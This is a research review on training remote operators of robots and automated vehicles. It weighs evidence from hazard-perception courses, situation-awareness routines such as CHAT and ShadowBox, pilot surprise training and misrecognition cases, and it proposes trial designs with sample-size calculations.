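A Dutch study, *Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026), suggests that hazard training may help learners get a licence without making them safer afterwards. It used 15 years of records from learners who had lessons in a simulator, some of whom also had about four hours of hazard training. Those learners practised where to look at junctions, with immediate feedback, then drove through scenes with latent hazards in which they could have a virtual crash.

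The trained learners needed an average of 39 hours of on-road lessons, compared with 43 for the others, and 64% passed their driving test at the first attempt, compared with 52%. But accident rates were similar in the first year after getting a licence, with 10% of 124 trained drivers reporting an accident, compared with 9% of 462 others.

These numbers are too small to rule out an important effect, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 percentage points fewer drivers with accidents to 7 points more. Learners also weren't randomly assigned to the training, which depended on whether their simulator had the right equipment, and they reported their own accidents. Kuipers works for Green Dino, the company that made the simulators and supplied the data, but this is less of a worry than it would be if the main finding had been what the company hoped for.

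The shorter lessons may be part of the explanation. In the Dutch data, drivers with fewer hours on the road reported slightly more traffic violations in their first year. If instructors let learners go sooner because of hazard training, the lost practice may offset some of the training's benefit. A company should be wary of shortening supervised work because trainees did well in a hazard course.

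### Why spotting more hazards may not prevent crashes

A driver can notice a hazard and still keep too small a safety margin. Kuipers and colleagues distinguish hazard awareness, the skill of detecting and anticipating particular dangers, from risk awareness, a general and largely unconscious tendency to keep a safety margin. They argue that training improves hazard awareness much more than risk awareness, which depends on emotion and motivation. Their results are consistent with this but can't prove it, because the study was too small to show that training had no effect on accidents.

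Evidence from the Australian course is more encouraging. An earlier trial, *A thousand years of crash experience in three hours*, found that trained drivers reacted to hazards sooner and kept longer following distances. The course had no significant effect on the other measures, which included speed choice and willingness to enter small gaps in traffic. Horswill and colleagues report that in a later study on real roads, trained drivers less often braked hard or exceeded the speed limit. So training can change behaviour as well as detection, at least for a while.

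A company can set a minimum distance from pedestrians and have the robot's software enforce it, so a remote operator who notices the worker behind the lorry doesn't also have to be cautious by temperament. New drivers lack this safeguard, because an instructor can't control how close a former pupil drives to a parked van.

Training can also do harm if it makes people overconfident. Horswill and colleagues note that many older driving courses were followed by more crashes, possibly because drivers felt more skilled and took more risks. Their course did not raise drivers' ratings of their own skill at either retest. It included exercises that compared each learner's response with an expert's, which had lowered people's self-ratings in earlier research. Operators could compare their responses with an expert's in the same way, using recordings of their own robots.

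Even a course that does prevent crashes may appear not to, because crashes are rare and have many causes. Thomas and colleagues cite an analysis of police reports in which poor visual scanning was a main failure in 43.6% of crashes among drivers aged 16 to 19. Suppose that hazard training prevented a quarter of these crashes. The total would fall by about 11%. The number of drivers that a study needs in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two yearly crash rates λ₁ and λ₂, is roughly

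n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂) / (ln(λ₁/λ₂))².

Detecting a fall from 0.09 crashes per driver without training to 0.08 with it would take about 13,000 drivers in each group. The Californian study had about 2,600, so it could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit, and one significant result among men doesn't make up for the small sample.

No delivery robot company employs 26,000 people, so a single company cannot judge its training by accidents. It can instead use more frequent events, such as near misses, wrong advice and robots that got stuck after an operator helped them. These are closer to what training is supposed to change, but the company should check that they become more common before accidents.

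### Hazard training before takeovers

People who recognise hazards sooner may also take over sooner and better, but only one trial discussed here tested this directly. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Safety in SAE Level-2 Vehicles through Hazard Perception*, studied 32 people who had held a licence for less than a year. The simulated car could steer and control its speed, but the driver had to watch the road and take over when necessary.

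The researchers divided the participants into four groups of eight. One group took a hazard course from the developers of RAPT, another watched videos about what the car could not do, and a third did both. The fourth learned only how to operate the car's automation. Each participant then made four drives and had to take over in each one to avoid a collision. Visible signs gave some warning of every hazard.

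The trial did not report takeover time; its nearest measure was how often drivers took over before the hazard developed. Compared with drivers who had learned only the controls, those with both kinds of training did this more often, and those with hazard training alone did it less often.

**Quality.** The researchers measured the smallest gap, in seconds, between the car and whatever was in front of it. Drivers trained in both the controls and hazards kept longer gaps than those trained only in the controls. When a single sign pointed to the hazard, they also kept longer gaps than drivers with only hazard training.

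Wang and colleagues conclude that hazard training is valuable when combined with training on the car's limits. But they report no significant difference in early takeovers or gaps between the group with both kinds of training and the group that learned only about the car's limits, so the trial can't show that the hazard training added anything. The combined group may also have done better simply because it had more training.

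The poor result for hazard training alone might be chance, since one or two unusual people can change the average of a group of eight. Another reasonable explanation is that someone who spots a pedestrian may leave the car to deal with it, not knowing that the car can't predict what the pedestrian will do. A remote operator could make the same mistake with a robot, so it makes sense to teach hazards together with the limits of the robot's software.

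In *Understanding take-over performance of high crash risk drivers during conditionally automated driving*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2020) put 48 drivers in a simulator and gave them 3, 4 or 5 seconds to take over before reaching a broken-down car. Drivers with two or fewer past accidents braked sooner than those with three or more. Lin and colleagues attribute this to better hazard perception, but they didn't train anyone. They found only a correlation between accident history and braking time, which isn't evidence that hazard training helps.

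The groups could have differed in other ways. In *Highly automated driving*, a study of individual abilities, working memory was the main predictor of whether people avoided a collision after taking over, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Any of these might explain both a better accident record and quicker braking. Braking for a broken-down car in the driver's own lane also requires little of the skill that RAPT teaches, because the car is an obvious obstacle rather than a latent hazard.

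Only one trial, with 32 people, supports the claim that hazard training improves takeovers, and no trial has shown that it shortens them. The participants weren't remote operators. They had been watching the road from the driver's seat, whereas a remote operator may join after the early signs of a hazard have passed out of view. Training people to notice these signs could help an operator who monitors a robot continuously more than one who joins only after the robot has stopped.

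### What an adequate trial would need

A better trial would use remote operators, or recruits who already know the display, and assign them at random to four groups: hazard training, training on the robot's limits, both, or neither. All four courses should be equally long, padded with unrelated lessons where necessary, so that no group does better just because it had more attention. Participants would then respond to new scenes from real robots, watching some from the start and joining others when the request for help arrived.

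The trial should measure speed of understanding, speed of action and quality of action separately. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) does part of this for drivers, using reaction times, drivers' own ratings and objective measures of quality over nine takeovers. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) offers a standard set of 12 motorway scenarios in which the driver has to understand the situation to choose the right action. Neither method suits a pavement robot as it stands, but a company could follow the same principles with its own recordings.

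Such a study would measure time to situation awareness with clips of different lengths, and takeover time with data from the control system. It would judge takeover quality by whether the operator chose the right action, kept a safe distance and left the robot alone when it needed no help. If hazard training works, operators should understand scenes sooner. They should also act sooner when a scene is urgent, but not when it is better to wait. If training shortened takeovers in both cases, it might only have made operators hasty.

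Participants should take the tests again after about three months, with scenes they haven't seen. Scorers should not know which training each participant had.

The trial would also have to be much larger than the one in the simulated car. Comparing two groups of eight people reliably detects only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations, roughly twice the average effect of hazard training on tests. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% probability takes 64 people on each side of the comparison. Four groups of 32 would be enough to estimate the average effect of each kind of training, because 64 of the 128 participants would have had it and 64 would not.

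Testing whether hazard training works only in combination with training on the robot's limits would take many more people. The test compares two differences, each with its own random error, so detecting an effect of half a standard deviation would take about 125 people in each of four groups, or 500 in all. Companies would probably have to run such a trial together, or start with students who have learned to use the display and then repeat the most promising comparison with working operators.

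## Training programmes for situation awareness and how they were tested

Hazard courses teach people which parts of a street can hide a danger. Other programmes teach a method for understanding any scene and checking that understanding, which might still help with dangers that no course has covered. In trials, people who learned such methods looked in better places and often acted sooner, but there is less evidence that they understood more.

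### What the programmes teach

Some programmes teach a scan routine, a fixed order of things to look at before acting. At the roadworks, an operator might look at every camera and then at the robot's status before touching the controls. This helps the operator remember where to look, but not understand what a raised hand means. Mica Endsley and Daniel Garland proposed situation awareness training for private pilots in 2000, and Cheryl Bolstad and colleagues (2010) evaluated computer modules that included practice in dividing attention between tasks.

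In self-questioning, the operator stops to ask what they have seen, what it means and what will happen next. Evelyn-Rose Saus and colleagues (2006) taught Norwegian police students this way by pausing scenes in a shooting simulator for discussion. Both the students and observers rated the trained group's awareness higher than that of a comparison group.

Other courses teach people to plan ahead, so that they know what to expect and notice when it doesn't happen. Trainees can also compare their judgements with those of experts, which may reveal mistakes they would not find by questioning themselves.

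### An airline course in thinking ahead

The European Commission sponsored ESSAI (Enhanced Safety through Situation Awareness Integration in training), a project that produced a one-day course for airline pilots. In *ESSAI*, Hörmann, Soll and colleagues (2003) report that pilots used an interactive DVD, practised new habits in a tactical decision game, flew two simulator scenarios and discussed them afterwards. Sixteen Airbus pilots took the course, while 16 others with similar experience had an ordinary simulator session. All the crews flew one test flight before the training and another after it.

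Two observers rated each crew's awareness at 18 events in the first flight and 21 in the second. They used a three-point scale of noticing, understanding and thinking ahead, which matches the three levels of situation awareness. The groups started out alike. After the training, most of the ESSAI crews moved up from understanding to thinking ahead, while the other crews did not. One of the clearest gains was in the briefing before descent, when pilots talk through what they expect. Both groups became better at managing threats such as bad weather and disruptive passengers, and the course had no significant extra effect.

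The observers were the simulator instructor and the psychologist running the experiment, so they probably knew which crews had taken the course. They also judged awareness from behaviour, so a crew that had learned to brief more fully could get a higher rating for revealing more of its thinking, even if it understood no more. Each group had only eight crews, and the comparison group had neither the DVD nor the game, so the result is promising but far from conclusive. The ratings also don't show whether any crew built awareness faster.

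A remote operator watching a robot approach roadworks could say beforehand what a lorry will probably do and what would show that it is doing something else, much as pilots brief before a descent. An operator who joins after the robot has stopped has no comparable event to prepare for.

### The CHAT routine

Practising taking over from an automated car does not necessarily teach drivers to look around first. In a simulator study at the University of Nottingham, drivers commuted for a week in a car that drove itself for part of the journey. They became better at controlling the car after taking over, but each day they spent longer on their phones or books and put less effort into rebuilding their awareness.

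The same research group then developed a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess, take over". Drivers check themselves, any hazards, their mirrors and their blind spot. They then assess their position, the road, the situation and their next step before taking the controls. Shaw, Large and Burnett tested the routine for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, and reported the results in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (2020).

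Eleven drivers spent 15 minutes on a narrated presentation about the car's limits, their own role and the routine. In one part, they viewed a takeover scene from above and worked out what to check, then heard an expert's commentary. Thirteen others spent 15 minutes reading a user manual. After a short practice drive, everyone made a journey with about ten minutes of automated driving, when they could do whatever they liked. They then had 60 seconds' notice to take over, followed by a ten-second countdown. As the notice began, another car came up close behind and stayed there.

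| | CHAT | User manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Time from the notice to the first look at the road or mirrors | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time before they stopped their own activity | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Mirror checks between the notice and taking control | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Drivers who saw the car behind | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |

The difference in the share of drivers who saw the car has a 95% confidence interval of about 28 to 85 percentage points, so it is large even at the lower bound. This shows better perception, but the researchers did not test whether drivers could predict what the car behind would do. They found no difference in how smoothly people drove or how close they came to other vehicles.

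CHAT drivers also waited 4.3 seconds after their last mirror check before starting to change lanes, compared with 2.2 seconds for the others. Shaw and colleagues interpret this as caution. It could also be a drawback, because a driver who waits longer after looking is acting on an older view of the traffic.

Part of the CHAT group's advantage arose before the notice. While the car drove itself, these drivers checked their mirrors more than twice as often, and five of the 11 were not busy with anything else when the notice came, compared with three of the 13. The training may therefore have helped drivers stay aware throughout as much as it helped them rebuild awareness quickly. An operator who monitors a robot continuously could benefit in both ways, but one who joins without having monitored it could benefit only from rebuilding awareness faster.

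A control room would need its own version of the routine. An operator might check that the picture is live, look at every camera, read the robot's reason for stopping, and predict what each moving person or vehicle will do. CHAT has eight things to check or assess, which would take eight seconds at one second each. That is reasonable for a robot that has stopped safely, but too long for a remote driver who has four seconds to avoid a hazard.

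### Drills for taking over

In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of explanation from that of practice. They divided 48 new drivers into three groups of 16. The first group learned only the basics of using the automation. The second also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility. The third had the same lessons as the second, then practised a three-step takeover four times, with feedback on their speed and accuracy. The steps were to stop the other task and scan the road, switch off the automation, then watch the traffic and choose a manoeuvre.

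In the test, drivers were doing sums or a memory task when a message told them to take over in 6 or 10 seconds because of roadworks or fog. Both fuller courses shortened takeover time by about 0.8 seconds compared with the basic one. Adding practice did not shorten it further, but only the drivers who had practised kept significantly closer to the centre of their lane than the basic group did.

The researchers did not test whether drivers understood the road any better. As with CHAT, the trained drivers also had a head start. Before the message, drivers given only the extra lessons spent about 15 percentage points less of their time looking at the other task than the basic group did, and those who had also practised spent 23 points less. A driver already watching the road can react sooner without understanding it any faster.

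Course content can also matter. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez in which drivers took over faster after training about their responsibilities than after training about the system's limits. They also cite Krampell and colleagues (2020), who found that knowing the limits can make drivers less willing to rely on the automation. Operators who have heard only about a robot's failures may step in before it has time to free itself, as the novices in the tunnel study did. Lessons on what a robot cannot do should therefore include examples of it recovering without help.

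### ShadowBox

ShadowBox lets trainees compare their judgement with that of experts, who need not be present. Neil Hintze, a New York fire officer, devised the method, and Gary Klein's company developed it further. Trainees work through a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank a short list of options and write down their reasons. They then see how a small panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note what they missed that the experts had considered.

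At the roadworks, the options might be to wait for the lorry to leave, guide the robot along the kerb, send it back to the last crossing or call a field crew. A trainee who ranks the kerb route first may learn that the experts ranked it last because the lorry's reversing lights were on. Trainees can also rank signs to watch or information to seek, which is closer to situation awareness than choosing actions is.

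Klein and Joseph Borders reported in 2016 that military trainees who had used ShadowBox came closer to the experts' ranking of options than an untrained group did. This shows that trainees can learn to share experts' priorities, at least in the short term. The result is weaker evidence about situation awareness, because the test took the same form as the training. Trainees also rank options from a prepared list without acting, so a better score does not show that they would understand a live scene sooner.

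Scores on such a test need a baseline for luck. One simple score adds up how many places each option is from its position in the experts' ranking. With n options, random rankings give an average of

(n² − 1)/3.

With four options, random ranking gives an average score of 5 and the worst possible score is 8, so a trainee who scores 4 has done only slightly better than chance. Swapping the two best options also raises the score by the same amount as swapping the two worst, so a company should record separately whether the trainee's first choice was acceptable.

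Experts can also agree and be wrong, so a company that uses its own recordings should check the panel's rankings against what happened to the robots. It should use scenes on which good operators disagree for discussion rather than scoring.

### How evaluations mislead

A test that resembles the training mostly shows whether people do what they were taught. Drivers trained with CHAT learned to check their mirrors, and the researchers then counted mirror checks and used a hazard visible only in the mirrors. Such a test is useful, since a routine only helps if people follow it. But training for control rooms also needs to be tested with important signs that lie outside the routine, such as a frozen picture or a worker shouting.

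The choice of comparison group can also make a course look better than it is. In a trial with 36 licensed pilots, an online course for people who fly alone improved situation awareness, but only compared with pilots who had no training. Any lesson that made them think about the subject for a few hours might have done the same. Rodak, Pełka and Kruszewski (2024), in *Automated Driving Systems*, used a more demanding design that compared practical training, e-learning and a short manual among 81 drivers. Such a comparison can help a company decide which form of training to pay for.

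Within weeks, people can lose much of what a hazard course taught them, and they can also stop bothering with a routine. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the CHAT habits last. In their earlier study of commuters, drivers made less effort to look around as taking over became routine, which gives some reason to doubt that the habits will last. Operators who have helped many robots without incident may drop the checks in the same way.

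Self-ratings are a poor substitute for any of these tests. The drivers who had read the manual did not rate their awareness significantly lower than the CHAT group did, although ten of the 13 had missed the car behind them. Rodak and colleagues describe Polish research on real roads in which most participants thought they drove well and knew assistance systems well, but few could work with the system properly. They recommend that the trainer and the driver rate the same skills, which would expose overconfidence, but trainers are not neutral judges of their own courses either.

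Unsuccessful courses may also go unreported. In research for the RAC Foundation's *Effectiveness of UK road safety behaviour change interventions* (2019), people who run British road safety programmes said that having their work judged can feel daunting, and that only positive results therefore get published. This is their impression, and they did not count missing studies, but it is a good reason to be cautious about a run of small successes.

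### A fairer test

A company could randomly assign operators to two courses that use the same recordings, trainer and number of hours. Both groups would decide what to do in each scene and find out how it ended. One group would also learn a scan routine, ask themselves questions about the scene and compare their answers with experts'. Any difference between the groups would come from the method rather than from extra practice or attention.

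The test could otherwise follow the trial proposed for hazard training, with viewing-time clips and new scenes that operators either watch from the start or join partway through. In some scenes, the crucial sign should fall outside the routine. Operators would also rate their confidence in each answer and handle simulated requests, some urgent and some not, as Sahaï, Barré and Bueno (2021) did with takeovers on public roads.

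| Pattern in the trained group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reaches the required level of understanding after less viewing | The course made operators faster at building awareness |
| Same speed, but a higher final level | They search more thoroughly or know what more of the signs mean |
| Improves only in scenes watched from the start | They monitor better but do not rebuild awareness faster |
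| Acts sooner, with no better understanding | They have become hastier |
| More confident, but no more accurate | The course has taught them to trust themselves too much |

A trial can be smaller if everyone is tested before the course as well as after it. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of r, the trial needs about 1 − r² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.7, the number of operators needed per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation falls from 64 to about 33.

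The saving is smaller if the company assigns whole shifts to a course, because people who work together tend to perform alike. With m people per shift and a correlation of ρ between colleagues' scores, the number needed grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For shifts of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, which raises the 33 to about 48. Assigning individuals is more efficient, but those who learn the routine may teach it to colleagues in the other group, which would hide some of its effect.

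Before the trial starts, the company should write down which result matters most and how large a gain would justify the cost, and commit to reporting the outcome either way. It should retest everyone after three months and check recordings of ordinary shifts to see whether the trained operators still use the routine. The comparison group can take the full course after the retest if the results show it is worth taking.

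## Training for situations nobody has rehearsed

Engineers tend to fix a robot's common failures first, so the requests that matter most to remote operators may be ones no course has covered. Airlines have the same problem. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in a recent five-year period, but still happen because training can't include every unexpected event. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, expect such events to become rarer and more individual as automation improves. If delivery robots develop in the same way, each software update will remove some easy requests and leave the unusual ones.

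### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

People can fail to handle even a well-practised emergency when it looks different from the version they rehearsed. In a study published in 2013, Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, in a realistic simulator. The pilots faced three emergencies that airlines rehearse routinely: a stall, in which the wings lose lift; wind shear, a sudden change of wind near the ground; and an engine failure during take-off.

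According to the press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they do in training. When the same emergencies arose in ways the pilots had not practised, they often struggled or made critical errors, and some did not recognise what was happening. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, add that the pilots' responses were slower and less accurate in the unpractised situations.

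The unfamiliar versions may simply have been harder. The other pilot worked for the researchers and acted only when asked, so the participants also lacked the help a real crew would give. But other experiments have changed little except what pilots expected. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) triggered a stall before the point they had announced (PsyPost, 2018), and found that surprised pilots had more trouble applying the stall procedure and took longer to respond. The researchers also distracted the pilots, which may explain part of the difference. The pilots still recovered without losing much height.

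*Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* describes a similar surprise test of 45 airline pilots. They were expecting a task at 480 feet when a sudden tailwind caused a stall at about 2,100 feet. All 45 recovered, but only 10 followed the whole procedure. Only 19 completed its most important step, which is to keep pushing the nose down until the stall warning stops. In the checks that accompanied their stall training, the average pilot reached the desired standard.

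In *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge*, Clewley and Nixon (2020) attribute such failures to situations that are not typical of their kind. People recognise a robin as a bird more easily than they do a penguin, and a pilot may likewise know an emergency mainly in its typical form. Clewley and Nixon asked 70 pilots to rate three kinds of unsafe landing approach from 1 (not at all typical) to 9 (very typical). Flying too fast scored 5.8, descending too fast 4.9 and having the engines at idle 4.7. The pilots were rating written descriptions, so the scores can't show that they would miss the less typical kinds in flight. Accident reports give this explanation some support. Before an Air France jet crashed in 2009 after losing reliable speed readings, 13 other crews had met similar faults, and at least nine of them had misdiagnosed the fault or failed to diagnose it.

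Clewley and Nixon also suggest that pilots in a predictable simulator session may not need to recognise anything, because they already know what is coming. Years of flying may not make up for this lack of practice in recognising situations. McKinney and Davis (2003) asked experienced pilots to rate US Air Force accident reports. Pilots with more flying hours were rated as making better decisions if they had practised the whole emergency, but hours made no clear difference if part of it was new.

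### Predictable and varied practice compared

Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested a remedy in 2018 by giving 20 airline pilots about half an hour of practice in a simulator that behaved like a small twin-propeller aircraft that few of them knew well. Each pilot flew 14 short runs, six with an engine failure on take-off, four with an engine failure on approach and four with a rudder failure.

For the ten pilots whose practice was predictable, the researchers explained what would fail and how to respond, and repeated the same failure several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. Their runs came in pairs, and they learned what the failure was after the first run of each pair. The next pair had a different failure. The timing, the wind and the side on which an engine failed also varied.

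The main test was at another airport with a shorter runway. The right engine slowly lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each failure separately, but nobody had shown them how to land with both. They had to realise that the aircraft would become uncontrollable if they flew slowly with a lot of power on one side.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
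|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 s (9 pilots) | 20.5 s (8 pilots) |
| Average time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 s (5 pilots) | 24.1 s (7 pilots) |
| How easy the failures were to understand, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 |

The difference in successful landings is large, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27 to 86 percentage points. The pilots' throttle use suggests that those with varied practice also understood the aircraft better. They used 19% of full power on average as they slowed to the critical speed, compared with 56% in the predictable group. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they began to lose control, which made things worse.

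The experiment doesn't show that varied practice helped pilots understand the problem faster. Neither difference in how long they took to name it was statistically significant, and eight of the 20 pilots never correctly named the rudder failure. For a control room, the result is better evidence about the quality of operators' decisions than about how quickly they build situation awareness.

Three pilots in the varied group, but none in the other group, briefly lost control during practice and may have learned from it, although the difference in landings remained significant without them. Varied practice combined hidden information, changing details and a mixed order, so nobody can tell which helped most. The test came soon after practice, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts.

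Pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to what they had practised. Their speed indicator began to read too low, and they had to notice that it disagreed with the other instruments. Those with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to name the fault, compared with 136 seconds for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51 seconds faster to 15 seconds slower. So there is good evidence that varied practice helped pilots use a principle in a new situation, but no clear evidence that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

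Landman told PsyPost that it was still unclear whether pilots need to be surprised or put under stress in training. A later experiment is relevant, although it did not compare training methods. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots fly eight scenarios while sorting spoken numbers into odd and even. Pilots who reported being more startled, meaning shocked by something sudden or threatening, sorted the numbers more slowly. Surprise had no significant link with sorting speed. A remote operator at a desk is less likely than a pilot to feel threatened, so puzzling scenes would probably be more useful than sudden noises in control-room training.

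### Why mixed practice can help

People who practise several tasks in mixed order often do worse during practice than people who repeat one task at a time, but may do better later. Psychologists call this effect contextual interference. One explanation is that switching makes people partly forget each solution, so they have to work it out again, as they will on the job. Another is that seeing different problems close together helps them notice how the problems differ.

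Varying the details of a single problem should also help learners recognise which cues matter. If every dropped wheel in a course happens beside a tree, a learner may take the tree as the sign. If some happen at kerbs and others at drains, the common feature is the tilted horizon, and the learner's schema is more likely to include it.

Repeating one task also makes practice scores misleading. Suppose a course covers four faults. If ten exercises in a row show a dropped wheel, a recruit who repeats the last answer will get at least nine right without looking at the screen. With the four faults mixed at random, the same strategy would be right about a quarter of the time. Scores may therefore fall after a company mixes its exercises only because recruits now have to recognise the fault. In Landman's experiment, the varied group took longer to name failures during practice but enjoyed it about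 as much as the other group.

Mixing different problems too early in training could overload beginners. To compare a dropped wheel with a frozen camera picture, a recruit has to know what each looks like, and someone still learning the display may not have enough attention left to compare them. Landman's study did not test this on beginners. Its participants were new to the aircraft but had worked as pilots for about 17 years on average.

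Recruits could sensibly learn each fault from a few labelled examples, then see it in different places, and only then meet the faults in mixed order without labels. A company could move each recruit on when they can name the fault in new clips, rather than after a fixed number of hours. To test when to start mixing, it can start earlier for half of an intake and compare the two halves a few months later.

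### A plan for robot failures

A company can plan varied practice with a grid of causes and settings. In this invented example, every robot has stopped and sent the same blocked-path alert. Operators practise the cells marked "train" and see the others only in tests.

| What has really happened | Street tree | Roadworks | Bus stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheel has dropped off an edge | Train | Train | Test |
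| The camera picture has frozen | Train | Test | Train |
| Someone is standing in the way and about to move | Test | Train | Train |
| False alarm: a reflection looked like an obstacle, and the robot will soon set off | Train | Train | Test |
| The robot is resting on a stone with its wheels off the ground | Test | Test | Test |
| The robot has the wrong position on its map | Test | Test | Test |

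Each row shows one cause in several settings. The company should also vary the weather, the time of day and the people in view, so that operators don't mistake any of these for signs of the cause.

Training should vary the cause of a problem while keeping the scene similar. Each column shows scenes that look alike but need different responses. At the tree, the operator should back up the robot if a wheel has dropped, restore the picture if it has frozen, and wait if the alarm is false. The clips should look as alike as possible at the start, so that the operator has to find the sign that distinguishes them.

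Pilots can often guess what is coming from patterns in a simulator session, Inside Science reports, so trainers can make the timing of problems harder to predict. If problems arrive every ten minutes, operators will be ready for the next one. A computer could instead give each minute a 10% chance of starting a problem. The average gap would still be ten minutes, but the time since the last problem wouldn't help operators predict the next. Other clues can also reveal when a problem is coming. In the 2026 experiment, the number-sorting task always accompanied the planned event, so Chen and colleagues also ran the task at other times to keep pilots from noticing the connection.

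Hiding when a problem will occur matters most in training people who monitor or drive a robot continuously. An assistant who joins after an alert already expects a problem. A trainer can still surprise this person by making the alert misleading or by adding a second fault just after they have solved the first.

Landman's varied-training group always knew that something would fail. Operators who train that way may look for a fault until they think they have found one. Some exercises should therefore be false alarms that need no intervention, but not so many that ignoring an alert becomes the best guess.

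The company should choose the scenes for the test before it writes the course, and keep those recordings from both trainers and operators. Operators will talk about the test, so it will need new scenes regularly. When a robot fails on the street in a way nobody has seen before, the recording could go into the test first and into the course a few months later.

No company can include every fault in its training. Notes from a NASA symposium on emergency training raise the idea of sorting abnormal events into groups of similar events and training one from each. Robot faults could sensibly be grouped by the reasoning they require. Dropped wheels and wheels off the ground belong together because both require the operator to compare what the wheels are doing with what the picture shows.

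### Reading the results of held-out tests

The grid tests three degrees of novelty. The single test cells in the first four rows pair a familiar cause with a familiar setting in a new combination, much as Casner's pilots met known emergencies in a new form. The robot on a stone is a new cause, but an operator can work it out from a practised principle because the wheels turn, the picture stays still and the horizon may be level; this case is closest to Landman's main test. The wrong map position, like the faulty speed indicator, has little to do with anything in the course.

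The company should report each of these scores separately, along with scores on new clips from the trained cells. An operator who gets 90% on the trained cells and 50% on new combinations has probably learned what particular scenes look like. One who gets 85% on both but does badly on the stone can recognise the faults covered in the course but may not understand why their signs appear.

Operators may also score lower on held-out scenes because those scenes are harder. To rule this out for the first four rows, the company can train half its operators on one set of combinations and half on another, then test everyone on both. Each scene will then be new to some operators and familiar to others. If both groups still do worse on the combinations they haven't practised, the difficulty of the scenes can't be the reason.

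The number of scenes matters as much as the number of operators. Suppose that success rates differ between scenes with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With S scenes, the standard error of the average as an estimate for new scenes of the same general kind is at least

20/√S percentage points.

With four scenes, this uncertainty is 10 points, and with 16 it is 5, however many operators take the test. A company that tests 200 people on four scenes will measure their performance on those scenes very accurately but still won't know how well they would do on a fifth. Scores for individuals are even less certain. Someone who solves six of eight new scenes could have a true success rate from about 35% to 97%.

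### What this training cannot promise

When a company tests operators on a scene held out of their training, it still picks the cause, decides which signs will be visible and knows that an answer exists. A truly new situation may offer no sign that anyone has learned to read, so success on held-out scenes can't show how an operator would cope with one.

A company can at least estimate how often such situations will arise. If it sorts n past requests into kinds, and n₁ of those kinds have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next request will be of a kind it has never seen is roughly

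n₁/n.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate, which works because the kinds of request seen only once are the recorded kinds most like those not yet seen. If 60 kinds occurred once among 20,000 requests, the chance that the next request is of a new kind is 0.3%. An operator who handles 40 requests per shift would meet a kind new to the whole company about once every eight shifts. The estimate depends on how finely staff sort the requests, and it will be too low if the robots have just moved to a new city.

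A company can train operators in what to do when nobody knows the answer. The commanders at the oil-tank fire were slow to call in experts. An operator could learn to keep the robot still if it is safe there, say what doesn't fit, and call an engineer or a field crew within a set time. In tests with an unrelated fault, such as a wrong map position, the company should give operators full marks for taking these steps, even if they never find the cause. Otherwise, operators will learn that a confident guess scores better than asking for help.

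## When experienced operators recognise the wrong situation

An operator who can tell that a situation is new can keep the robot still and call for help, but nothing prompts them to do this when a new situation looks familiar. Experience is then a disadvantage, because the pattern they have recognised affects where they look next and how they interpret what they see.

### How a wrong reading survives

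For example, a driverless taxi is behind a van with its hazard lights on and its rear door open. A remote assistant who has seen hundreds of delivery stops takes this for another one, but the van's driver has stopped to help a cyclist lying in the road just ahead, out of view of the taxi's camera.

The lights and the open door are strong cues for the delivery schema, which leads the assistant to assume that the driver, who isn't on camera, is in a nearby building. The assistant then checks what matters at a delivery, mainly whether the opposite lane is clear, and may never look at the two pedestrians staring at the road in front of the van. An assistant who does notice them can easily assume they are waiting to cross. These assumptions and checks would be right at almost any other van, so the assistant doesn't sense any risk.

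People can see what they expect instead of what is there. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describe a 1949 experiment with playing cards in the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts. People had to look at these cards for much longer than normal ones to describe them correctly. Even after a full second, they reported many of the cards in the usual colour. An operator may likewise need far more time to understand an unusual scene than a typical one, without feeling that anything is missing.

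In a well-documented military case from 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The US Navy's investigation concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Nobody can separate these causes after the event, so experiments are better evidence of the effect of a familiar idea alone.

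### Chess players who kept looking at the old solution

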